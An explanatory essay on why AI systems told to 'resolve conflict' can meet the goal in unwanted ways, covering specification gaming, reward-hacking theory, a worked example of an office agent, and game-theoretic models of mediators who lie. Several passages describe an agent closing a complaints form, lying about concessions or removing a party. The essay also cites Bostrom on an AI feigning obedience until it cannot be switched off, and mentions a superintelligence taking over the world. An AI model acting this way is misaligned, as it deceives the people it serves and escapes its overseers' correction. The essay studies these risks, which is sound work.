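# AI systems told to "resolve conflict": why the goal is given and how it can produce unconventional strategies

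## What "resolve conflict" means and why AI systems are given this goal

People ask AI systems to resolve conflicts between disputants, between states, between aircraft on crossing paths and between programmers' changes to the same file. The request usually specifies an end state but gives little guidance on how to reach it. For example, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three strangers had five minutes to discuss in an online chat how to divide money among three charities. The researchers added a large language model (a program that learns from text and writes replies) as a facilitator to guide the discussion. In the simplest version, the model's standing instruction was a single sentence telling it to help the group explore the options and "move towards group consensus on an exact allocation spread".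 A form that the model filled in before each turn added advice on when to speak, mainly that it should do so rarely.

To measure success, the researchers asked each participant to write down a split before and after the discussion. They then computed Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when everyone gives the same figures and 0 when the figures agree no better than chance. They rescaled it as (300α + 100)/4 and capped the result between 0 and 100, so perfect agreement scores 100 and chance agreement scores 25. The main outcome was the change in this score from the first split to the second.

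The score could rise by the same amount whether the three participants persuaded one another or split the difference, or one gave way because the other two typed faster. The researchers also told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more say over a real $7,200 donation, so someone who still disagreed had a reason to enter the group's figures anyway. The one-sentence instruction does not rank these outcomes. In a longer prompt for another facilitator, the same researchers also counted open recognition of a stable disagreement as consensus. A facilitator could meet that definition without bringing the three splits closer together or changing the score.

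An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, often over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use tools, create files and delegate tasks to other agents with little or no human oversight. The charity facilitator is a more limited agent, since it could only talk or keep quiet. An agent's objective is what people tell it or train it to achieve, either through an instruction in words or a numerical reward. An objective is open-ended when it specifies a desired outcome but not which means are acceptable.

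Developers cannot give a computer a direct measure of whether people have really settled their differences, so they choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. A conflict measure is a proxy used to decide whether a conflict is over, such as the number of complaints filed, the number of attacks, or a score for agreement. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misspecification" for the failure in which an objective is an imperfect proxy for the developer's intention. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that exploits the gap between the objective and the intention. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as meeting the letter of an objective while missing the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a related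 term, "perverse instantiation", for fulfilling a stated goal in a way that the person who set it would reject. "Unconventional strategy" is a broader term for any means of reducing conflict, good or bad, that the person who set the goal did not foresee.

### Aims, hostility and records

The word "conflict" can refer to at least three things. The first is incompatible aims, where one party cannot get what it wants unless another goes without. The second is hostile behaviour between parties, such as shelling, suing or shouting. The third is the recorded signs of either, such as complaint forms, casualty counts and declarations of war. Outside observers and AI systems often have only these records to go on.

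Records of conflict can easily fail to reflect actual hostility. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, observe that United Nations member states no longer declare war on each other, while costly conflicts between states continue. Anyone who measured war by counting declarations would wrongly conclude that it had nearly vanished.

Fighting can also stop while the parties' aims remain incompatible, as it has along many armistice lines. Peace researchers call this negative peace, meaning the absence of open violence, whether or not its causes remain. Hostility can also outlast a settlement. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent in December 1814, and two weeks later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans.

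Software provides unusually clear evidence here because people can check each recorded conflict individually. When two programmers change copies of the same file, a version-control system, which keeps the history of a program's files, tries to combine the copies. If both programmers changed the same lines, the system leaves both versions in the file between rows of marker symbols, which record the conflict. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) uses a collection of 180 such cases from 180 open-source projects. The collection labels 136 as true conflicts, in which the two changes were incompatible, and 44 as false conflicts, in which the text overlapped but the changes were compatible. About a quarter of the recorded conflicts therefore involved no incompatible aims.

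The opposite error, missing a real conflict, is also common enough that people have built tools to catch it. A merge can leave no markers and still produce a broken program, for example when one programmer renames a function while another, in a different file, keeps using the old name. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025) describes tools that merge the text, then build and test the combined program and treat any errors as signs of further conflict. Deleting the marker lines from a file also leaves the clash between the two changes unresolved.

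### Where people set this goal

The uses differ widely in how many means the system can choose from. Early expert systems had almost no choice. These programs hold if-then rules, and the known facts often satisfy the conditions of several rules at once, so the program has to pick one to apply. Programmers call this step "conflict resolution" and set the policy for it in advance. One policy picks the rule with the most conditions, so that exceptions are caught before general cases. Others pick the rule that matches the newest facts, or skip any rule that has already run on the same facts, which keeps the program from looping. A program can also take the first rule in the list or choose at random. The conflict involves no people, and the program can resolve it only by applying the policy.

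Systems that keep aircraft apart have slightly more room in how they resolve a conflict. In air traffic, a conflict is a forecast that two aircraft will come closer than the minimum distance if they stay on their present courses. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The equipment has few options, and conflict is measured by distance, which is very close to what people care about.

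A system that merges software can write any text into the disputed passage. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) collects 7,938 conflicts in 11 programming languages from 1,439 public repositories and treats what the programmers committed as the right answer. The best models evaluated got fewer than 60 per cent right. Shen cites earlier work which found that developers settle a large fraction of true conflicts by keeping all of one side's edits and dropping the other's. That may be appropriate for code, but it would be alarming as a general way of resolving conflicts between people.

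When the parties are people, it is harder to tell whether a conflict is over. Online marketplaces and some tribunals use software that collects both sides' accounts of a small claim, helps them work towards terms and tracks the case until it closes. A case can close because both sides are satisfied or because the buyer gave up. Other systems act as mediators, which help disputants reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Some facilitate group decisions, as the facilitator in the charity chat did, though it did not significantly raise agreement. Researchers have also tested language models as decision-makers and advisers in simulated international crises, where the available moves can range from a private message to a nuclear attack.

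The most ambitious version of the goal is for a very capable AI to help keep the peace between states. This remains speculative. Carayannis and Draper propose instead that states agree a treaty to end existing wars and constrain a future artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. They hope the treaty might also influence the superintelligence itself, particularly if it valued peace. They also discuss an idea from earlier writers, that the first superintelligence could take control of the whole world, and judge this a high risk for everyone except the state that owned it and that state's allies. A world under one dominant power might well have no wars between states, so such a takeover could meet the literal goal "end war" even if most governments regarded it as a catastrophe.

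### Why the means stay open

One difficulty with writing the acceptable means into the instruction is that a list drawn up in advance covers too few cases. The older merge tools work from fixed heuristics and leave a conflict unresolved when none applies. Of the 49 true conflicts that Shen used for comparison, the tool KDiff3 left 45 unresolved. AutoMerge, the strongest of the five tools overall, left 10 unresolved and matched the developers' own resolution in 37 per cent of the 49. Shen required two language models to answer every time, and they matched the developers in 55 and 59 per cent. On the cases where the older tools did produce an answer, the best of them was about as accurate as the weaker model. Most of the models' advantage came from attempting conflicts that the tools had left unresolved.

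Schesch and Ernst recount a similar comparison between two earlier systems. MergeBERT chose among nine set patterns, such as keeping the left text or joining the two, and MergeGen, which wrote its own text, did only slightly better. Nine patterns are evidently enough for many software conflicts, but a list of nine acceptable settlements would cover far fewer custody or border disputes. Specifying acceptable solutions in advance is harder still because, as Bengio and colleagues note, when a system faces a very large set of possible situations, its developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use it.

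People who set these goals also leave the means open because they hope the system will find solutions that people have missed. AlphaGo was a program whose objective was to win at the board game Go. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that surprised human experts and, according to Krakovna and colleagues, proved pivotal. An instruction to play only moves that experts would recommend might well have excluded it.

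Human mediators also value unexpected solutions. Mary Parker Follett, who wrote about management in the 1920s, described a small library room where she wanted the window shut and another reader wanted it open. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This was better than leaving the first window open, shut or half-open, but someone who had listed only those options beforehand would have missed it. An unconventional strategy may therefore be better than anything the person who set the goal had in mind. But the freedom that lets a system find such a strategy also lets it find unexpected solutions that are bad. Krakovna and colleagues place welcome and unwelcome novelties on one spectrum and say that they have no objective way to distinguish them.

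Counting closed cases also takes less work than judging whether a mediator dealt fairly with both sides. A line of code can do the counting, but judging fairness requires someone to read the whole exchange and know what fair dealing looks like. Schesch and Ernst needed no human labelling for their thousands of conflicts, because a program could compare each model's text with the text in the repository. They contrast this with SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems that scores answers by running tests. Cleaning it up took 93 professional developers and left 500 usable problems out of 2,294.

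Another reason to avoid tests was that passing them is a proxy for correctness, and automated systems have a record of gaming it. Some early repair programs made faulty software pass by deleting functionality or the tests themselves.

The measure that Schesch and Ernst chose instead has its own bias, towards caution. When they trained their own model on merge conflicts, they told it to return the conflict unchanged if the programmers' intent was ambiguous, and they built the same advice into the reward. For the resolution itself, the model earned 1 point if it matched the developer's text exactly, 0.5 if it matched apart from comments and spacing, 0.1 if it left the conflict in place, and nothing otherwise. This discourages reckless guessing, as they intended, but it also gives no credit for sound resolutions that differ more substantially from the developer's. Schesch and Ernst acknowledge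 that developers sometimes rewrite a disputed passage into something cleaner than either side's version. A model that found a different and better rewrite would score zero, less than if it had left the conflict alone.

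## Why the literal goal permits unwanted solutions

Most measures of conflict reach zero in many different situations. An office may receive no complaints because colleagues have settled their quarrel or because it has abolished its complaints procedure. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, by the sociologist Johan Galtung (1969), makes a similar point about peace. It keeps the everyday principle that peace is the absence of violence, and points out that this makes peace a region rather than a point, since it includes every social order without violence, however much those orders differ in other ways.

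Suppose a system's goal is to reach M(s) = 0, where M(s) is the value of the conflict measure in a state of the world s. An optimiser, meaning any process that searches possible actions for the one that scores best, will prefer an action that reliably leads to a state where M is zero to one that might fail. If several actions get there, the choice between them depends on something outside the goal, such as which uses the fewest resources or which the search tried first. The person who set the goal probably imagined the parties talking and coming to terms, but the goal doesn't favour that ending over any other state where M is zero. Agreement between people also tends to be slow and uncertain, which makes the optimiser less likely to pursue it.

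An AI system can resolve conflict in an unwanted way if its measure of success leaves out something people care about and its possible actions include a shortcut. The system doesn't have to be hostile or even very clever. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners causes little trouble of this kind because it can't ground an airline to keep two aircraft apart.

### Routes to a lower count

At least seven kinds of action can bring a conflict measure down:

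- Agreement. The parties settle on terms they both accept.
- Separation. The parties stop meeting and go on disagreeing.
- Removing a party. Someone dismisses, bans, exiles or kills one side.
- Suppressing complaint. The quarrel continues, but the parties can't report it or are afraid to.
- Changing what people want. One side stops wanting the disputed thing, whether through honest persuasion or through manipulation.
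- Deceiving them. One side wrongly believes that it has won, or that the other side has given way.
- Altering the record. The count changes and nothing else does.

Only agreement or a change in what the parties want deals with incompatible aims. Separation and removal stop hostile behaviour, and deception stops it for as long as the lie is believed. Suppressing complaints and altering the record may leave the hostility unchanged.

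None of the seven solutions is wrong in every case. Courts separate violent people from their families, employers dismiss bullies, and good mediators often help people realize they want something other than what they first demanded. Agreement can also be bad, since people sometimes agree out of fear. Judging these cases requires knowing how the conflict stopped, which a count of incidents doesn't show.

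In machine learning, the last route is called reward tampering, which means that an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. Some researchers separate it from reward gaming, in which an agent earns an undeservedly high reward without tampering, but Skalse and colleagues find that distinction somewhat imprecise. In an office that counts complaints each month, for example, deleting filed complaints is tampering and making the form impossible to find is arguably just gaming, but either one brings the total to zero.

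### Twenty complaints a month

Suppose a workplace records 20 complaints a month, most of them from two people who can't stand each other. A manager gives an AI agent access to the personnel system and tells it to minimize the number of complaints. The agent has five options and knows what each will do.

| Action | Expected complaints a month |
|---|---|
| Close the complaints form | 0 |
| Transfer one party | 1 |
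| Tell each side, falsely, that the other has made concessions | 2 |
| Keep the parties apart | 3 |
| Mediate | 8.8 |

Mediation succeeds with probability 0.7 and leaves 4 complaints; otherwise, all 20 remain. The expected number of complaints is therefore 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8. Mediation, the solution the manager had in mind, ranks last of the five.

A more skilful mediator wouldn't change this. If mediation succeeds with probability p, the expected number of complaints is 20 − 16p. This falls to 4 when success is certain, which is still more than the 3 from keeping the parties apart. Even if mediation always left no complaints, it would only tie with closing the form.

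Suppose the manager finds out, reopens the form and forbids the agent to close it. The agent's best remaining action is to transfer one of the parties. If the manager forbids that too, the agent lies about concessions, and if he forbids lying, it keeps the parties apart. After a fourth ban the agent mediates, but only because the example has five options. An agent with real access to a personnel system would have many more. It could require a supervisor's signature on every complaint, or offer the more persistent complainant a bonus for staying quiet. Any action that brings the expected count below 8.8 ranks above mediation, so the manager has to think of each one before the agent does.

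A less demanding target doesn't help much either. If the target is five complaints or fewer, the four shortcuts always meet it, while mediation meets it only 70 per cent of the time. If the manager asks only for a 70 per cent chance of five or fewer, all five actions qualify. The agent might then mediate, but the goal gives it no reason to choose mediation over the shortcuts.

The numbers in this example were chosen to produce this result. In a real office, staff who found the form closed might go to a union or a lawyer, and a transferred employee might sue. Counting those events too could change the ranking, but the manager would then have to ask what the new measure leaves out.

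### What happens to the things a goal omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a goal that omits some of what a human cares about. The human cares about L attributes of the world but tells a robot about only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The human's utility U, a number for how good a state s of the world is, rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for resources, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, in which C also rises with every attribute, limits how much of everything the world can contain at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Within these limits, the robot maximizes a proxy utility that depends only on the J attributes the human mentioned.

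The first result is that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designer gives the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

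Suppose, as an invented example, that the two mentioned attributes, revenue and engagement, start at 3 and the two unmentioned ones start at 6, for a utility of 18. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through the state in which all four attributes equal 5. Utility there is 20, the highest possible, so a designer who checked at that point would be pleased. But the robot continues because its proxy can still increase. If the floor is zero, it ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

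Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result is a proof that the eventual loss can exceed any limit if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). This holds, for example, when total benefit and total resource use are each sums over the attributes, increasing any attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor. In the numerical example, the floor of zero limited the damage.

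In the office example, the manager mentioned the number of complaints but not whether staff can speak up, are told the truth or keep their posts. Closing the complaint form, lying about concessions and transferring someone can each lower the count by sacrificing one of these.

Whether this result applies to real disputes depends mainly on whether the attributes compete. Mary Parker Follett's two library readers got fresh air without a draught because the next room was empty. While such solutions remain, a system can lower a conflict measure without making anyone worse off. The theorem describes what happens when they run out and the system keeps optimising. A chatbot that guides a five-minute discussion is far from that point, but an agent with months of control over an organisation's records and rotas might reach it. Loss is also no longer guaranteed if the robot can hold every unmentioned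 attribute constant, or if people keep revising the proxy as the world changes.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy could ever mislead an optimiser. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random with set probabilities. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If no such pair exists, they are unhackable. Closing the form and mediating are such a pair, because closing the form scores better on the complaint count and mediating scores better on what the manager really wants.

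Leaving something out of a proxy doesn't always make it hackable. One paper gives the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb for this example, a designer can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any one of the details that remain. In a dispute, honesty and the freedom to complain probably matter too much to be omitted under this rule.

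The result is much stricter when the set includes every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it is constant, and so ranks no policy above another, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, in which case it hardly simplifies the true reward.

A proxy that ranks outcomes correctly can still misrank policies that involve chance. Suppose an employer values doing nothing at 0, keeping the parties apart at 2 and successful mediation at 10, while a proxy scores them 0, 5 and 10. Both rank the three outcomes in the same order. But a policy that achieves mediation with probability 0.35 and otherwise does nothing is worth 3.5 on both scales. The employer would therefore prefer it to keeping the parties apart, but the proxy scores it lower. Whenever two reward functions space the same outcomes differently, some gamble ranks above a guaranteed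 outcome under one and below it under the other. The proof works this way for policies that can depend on past events. For policies that respond only to the current situation, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer argument. The conclusion holds even if one considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of chance.

If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In the office example, if the agent may only mediate or do nothing, the complaint count is a good guide, because mediation results in fewer complaints (8.8 against 20) and the manager prefers it too. This fits the least worrying uses of conflict resolution, such as an expert system that picks one rule from a list. Its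 policy for choosing is crude and leaves very little room for surprises. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, unless one stops optimising rewards.

They also concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only disagreement with the true reward is over a policy that scores badly on the proxy but would do enormous good. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so a dishwashing reward that undervalues one does no practical harm. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in practice.

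A later definition of reward hacking makes it easier for a policy to count as safe. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one. In the office example, if the manager used to do nothing, keeping the parties apart may well leave everyone better off than before. It would then not count as reward hacking under the later definition, although the complaint count still wrongly ranks it above mediation. The later definition is probably closer to what people mean when they say that a system has gone wrong,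 but the earlier one is better for detecting when a system's strategy is not the best available.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm eventually occurs, provided that the attributes compete and the optimiser keeps going. Skalse and colleagues assume much less about the world, but prove only that a misleading pair of policies exists. Neither result gives the probability that a particular system will find a shortcut, which requires experiments to estimate.

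### Earlier warnings

Writers described the problem long before anyone proved theorems about it. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, traces perverse instantiation back to stories about genies and King Midas, and says the idea had been applied to AI by 1947, in the story "With Folded Hands".

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, giant computers called the Machines run the world economy. One character says that no serious conflict can arise while they do. Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a mercury mine falls behind and a canal opens two months late. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, discovers that the people harmed by these problems belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He suspects sabotage and wants to outlaw the society.

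The robot expert Susan Calvin has another explanation. The Machines must not allow humanity to come to harm, and humanity would suffer badly without them, so they are quietly easing their opponents out of positions of influence. They keep the reason secret because knowing it would make people unhappy. Of the seven routes, they use the removal of a party and a kind of deception. The harm to each person is small, since one man who loses his factory soon has another job. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks the outcome may be wonderful. She admits that she is guessing, and nobody in the story can check.

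In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about this problem in real machines. He began with programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He took this as proof that machines can find strategies their makers did not foresee. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough of them. Its makers would have to use war games with written rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, Wiener thought, the machine might well win on points at the cost of national survival.

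Wiener advised that if a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt, its users had better make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Speed matters because people can correct a slower machine before it does much harm. In the office example, a manager who reads the complaints file every morning can reopen the form by lunchtime.

Galtung examined the goal itself. He argued that if violence means only that somebody deliberately injures or kills somebody else, then "highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace". Peace in this narrow sense is called negative peace. George Washington University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework* notes that Galtung made the term popular but did not invent the contrast between negative and positive peace. Martin Luther King had already drawn it in his 1963 letter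 from Birmingham jail, where he complained of moderates who preferred an absence of tension to the presence of justice.

In 1967, according to TRANSCEND's *On Johan Galtung’s Approach to Peace Studies*, Galtung described the better condition, positive peace, as cooperation and integration between human societies. Two years later he defined it as the absence of structural violence. This definition relied on a much broader idea of violence, as anything that keeps people's physical and mental condition below what it could have been. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable and so not violence, but the same death in 1969 was violence because medicine could have prevented it. Violence in this sense doesn't require an attacker. Galtung calls it personal violence when one husband beats his wife, and structural violence when a million husbands keep a million wives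 in ignorance.

A goal of positive peace would rule out several of the shortcuts. Galtung counts lies, threats and indoctrination as psychological violence, so quiet that depends on them isn't peace in his sense. But somebody has to judge what people's lives could have been, a notion Galtung himself calls highly problematic. A system can count shells or complaints, but it can't directly measure unrealised potential. Whoever deploys it has to choose a proxy, such as literacy or life expectancy, which will also leave things out.

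He also saw some use in vagueness. Opponents who would reject each other's precise terms can all say that they want peace, and saying so together may bring them closer. Spelling out a goal can therefore start a new quarrel. For example, two states might both accept an AI adviser whose task is to keep the peace, then disagree about a list of what it may do.

Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation, which John Danaher discusses in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, follow the same pattern as the manager's four bans. Programmers give a superintelligence the goal of making people smile, expecting it to use jokes, and it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a grin. If they forbid it to interfere with faces, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls the facial muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure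 centres. Danaher explains that people consider only a few of the possible ways to reach a goal because habit and instinct filter out the rest before they come to mind, but an AI may have no such filter.

Bostrom is no more hopeful about modest goals. An AI that wants only a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it always has some reason to make more or check again. Giving it a target probability, say 95 per cent, doesn't guarantee that it will choose a method people would find sensible. These arguments concern an AI so powerful that nobody can stop it, and the scale of the catastrophe depends on that assumption. But the same mechanism could lead an office agent with no special powers to close a form.

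### "It would know what we meant"

Bostrom argues that a system clever enough to find these shortcuts might well know that nobody wanted them and still use them. In his example, the system's final goal is to make people happy, which is a different goal from doing what the programmers meant. It would therefore "care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might even use its understanding to appear obedient until nobody could switch it off.

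People, too, can know what an instruction is for without acting on that knowledge. A call-centre worker whose pay depends on the number of calls he closes may cut off difficult callers even though he knows the company wants its customers helped. Knowing this affects what he does only if he also cares about the company, the callers or his own reputation.

Employers can give vague instructions because most employees care to some extent about what the instructions are meant to achieve. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying an AI system's rewards to writing employment and other contracts, which never cover every case. People fill the gaps by treating their community's view that an act is wrong as a reason not to do it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some technical equivalent, and that badly specified rewards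 are a fundamental problem and not just the product of careless engineering. Even in people, this mechanism is far from reliable. University admissions staff almost certainly understood what universities are for, yet Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 12* put the objection more forcefully. Suppose an AI is told to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or otherwise preventing the world from going on as usual. If it can't understand "going on as usual", we have no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either. Interpreting the task and interpreting its limits take the same ability, so it would be odd for a system to master one and completely miss the other.

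This is a good argument about goals given to a system in words, but it has little force against goals that consist of a number. If engineers build the office agent to minimise the complaints total, the agent doesn't interpret that total, so it could understand what the manager wanted and still close the form. Danaher notes a related criticism by Richard Loosemore, that the worry about literal-minded machines assumes one particular way of building them. Danaher also thinks Bostrom's reply creates a problem. If an AI might behave well only to avoid correction, its good behaviour is no longer evidence of good aims, and it becomes hard to say what observation would count against Bostrom's view.

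The objection applies better to language models than to the machines Bostrom had in mind. A manager who types "please get these complaints down" is not giving the model a quantity it was built to maximise. Developers train such models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people tend to mark down an answer that satisfies the words of a request but ignores its obvious purpose. This training teaches the model what users mean and also makes it more likely to act on that understanding. A model trained in this way would probably propose talking to the two employees, and would object if someone suggested closing the form.

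Training can create the same gap between the stated goal and the intended one, because the judges' marks are also a proxy. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards learned from human feedback almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a system in a controlled setting and checking the result before anyone relies on it. A judge who reads only the final settlement in a dispute can't tell whether the mediator obtained it with true or false reports, and will mark both the same. Developers also train models on tasks that a program scores automatically, as Schesch and Ernst did with merge conflicts. A model trained long enough to raise the number of closed cases would be under much the same pressure as the office agent, whatever its instructions.

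Even a model that always acts on the intention it infers needs an intention that determines what to do. Neither of Follett's readers had thought of the window in the next room, so nobody had intended the best solution. Several people's intentions might also count in a dispute, and those people disagree. The manager's own wishes may not help either. If an inspection is due next month and he only wants a clean file, an agent that correctly infers this has a reason to close the form.

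## Why a mediator who wants only peace has reason to mislead

The office agent in the earlier example could reduce complaints by lying about concessions, but only if the two employees believed it. Game theorists have studied when disputants should believe a human mediator. They find that a mediator who cares only about peace is less credible, because such a mediator has a reason to lie whenever the truth would encourage someone to fight.

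After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered that it wouldn't, and asked why the envoy was telling him this. The warning was true, but Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that Galtieri had little reason to believe it. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted to give the same warning even if he had thought Britain was bluffing.

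In 1999, when NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin had more success. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed them because Russia was on Serbia's side and wouldn't have frightened it into a needless concession. Kydd acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

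A mediator who wants to avoid a war has reason to mislead both sides, even with no preference between settlements. Telling each side that the other is strong and determined encourages both to make concessions, whether or not the warning is true. Both sides can work this out, so they ignore the warning.

### Kydd's model

In Kydd's model, one side holds most of a disputed thing and offers a share of it to an opponent, who accepts or fights. The side making the offer doesn't know how much a fight would harm the opponent. The mediator has imperfect information about this and can report, before the offer, that the opponent is probably strong (a fight would do it little harm) or probably weak (a fight would do it a lot of harm). Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them. If the side making the offer believes that the opponent is weak, it offers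 less, and a smaller offer is more likely to end in fighting.

In Kydd's numerical illustration, the side making the offer holds 60 per cent of the disputed thing and would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight. The mediator's information is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the mediator learns that the opponent is probably weak and reports this honestly, Kydd's formulas give an offer of 50 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of conflict. If the mediator falsely reports a strong opponent and is believed, the offer rises to about 58 per cent and the chance of conflict falls to about 3 per cent, so a mediator who wants only peace will lie.

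A mediator who also wants the listener to keep a large share has a reason to be honest, because a false warning leads the listener to give away more than necessary. Let bias be 0 for a mediator who doesn't care about the terms and 1 for one who values the listener's share as much as the listener does. With the same numbers, the mediator is honest whatever it learns only if its bias is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Below that range, it exaggerates the danger. Above it, the mediator wants the listener to stand firm even in cases where the listener would concede if they knew the same facts.

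Kydd supports the argument with two studies of real conflicts. One found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. The other found that a state challenging the status quo did worse in a crisis when it was allied with the mediator, which fits the idea that mediators win concessions from their own side. Kydd admits that many mediators in the second study were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats on their allies, so the study is weak evidence about which mediators people believe.

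The model also covers only warnings, though mediators make proposals and set agendas too. And bias doesn't always help. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, studies mediators who try to build trust between two parties in a single round, and finds that a mediator biased towards one side is as ineffective as one who wants only cooperation. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, suggest another source of credibility: democratic governments risk more by deceiving disputants, because their press is more likely to find out.

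### What a known rule can achieve

An unbiased mediator can still persuade people by following a rule that they know and it can't abandon. Suppose side A must choose between fighting and a peaceful split worth 0.5 to it. Fighting is worth 0.2 to A against a strong opponent and 0.7 against a weak one. The opponent is strong with probability 0.3 and will accept the split either way. The mediator knows which kind of opponent A faces, but A doesn't.

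Without a mediator, A expects 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55 from fighting, which is more than 0.5, so it fights. If the mediator always reports honestly, A settles with strong opponents and fights weak ones, which brings peace in 30 per cent of cases. If A knows that a mediator who wants only peace will say "strong" every time, A learns nothing from the report and fights in every case.

Now suppose the mediator commits to a rule. It always says "strong" of a strong opponent, and it says "strong" of a weak one with probability r. If A believes that the opponent is strong with probability μ, fighting is worth 0.2μ + 0.7(1 − μ) = 0.7 − 0.5μ. This is no more than 0.5 when μ is at least 0.4, so A accepts the split at that belief or above. After A hears "strong", Bayes' rule gives

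μ = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7r).

If μ is 0.4, then 0.3 + 0.7r = 0.75, so r is about 0.64. The mediator says "strong" in 75 per cent of cases, and A settles each time. In the other 25 per cent, the mediator admits that the opponent is weak, and A fights.

Those admissions make the word "strong" credible. But each one leads to a fight that the mediator could have prevented by saying "strong" instead. If A suspects that the mediator will always say "strong" to prevent a fight, A again learns nothing from the word, and the chance of peace falls back to zero.

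The rule gives A an average result of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.55, the same as it could get by fighting without a mediator. Honest reports would give it 0.64. A would therefore prefer an honest mediator, while a weak opponent that fears a fight would prefer one who follows the rule.

### A mediator who knows nothing

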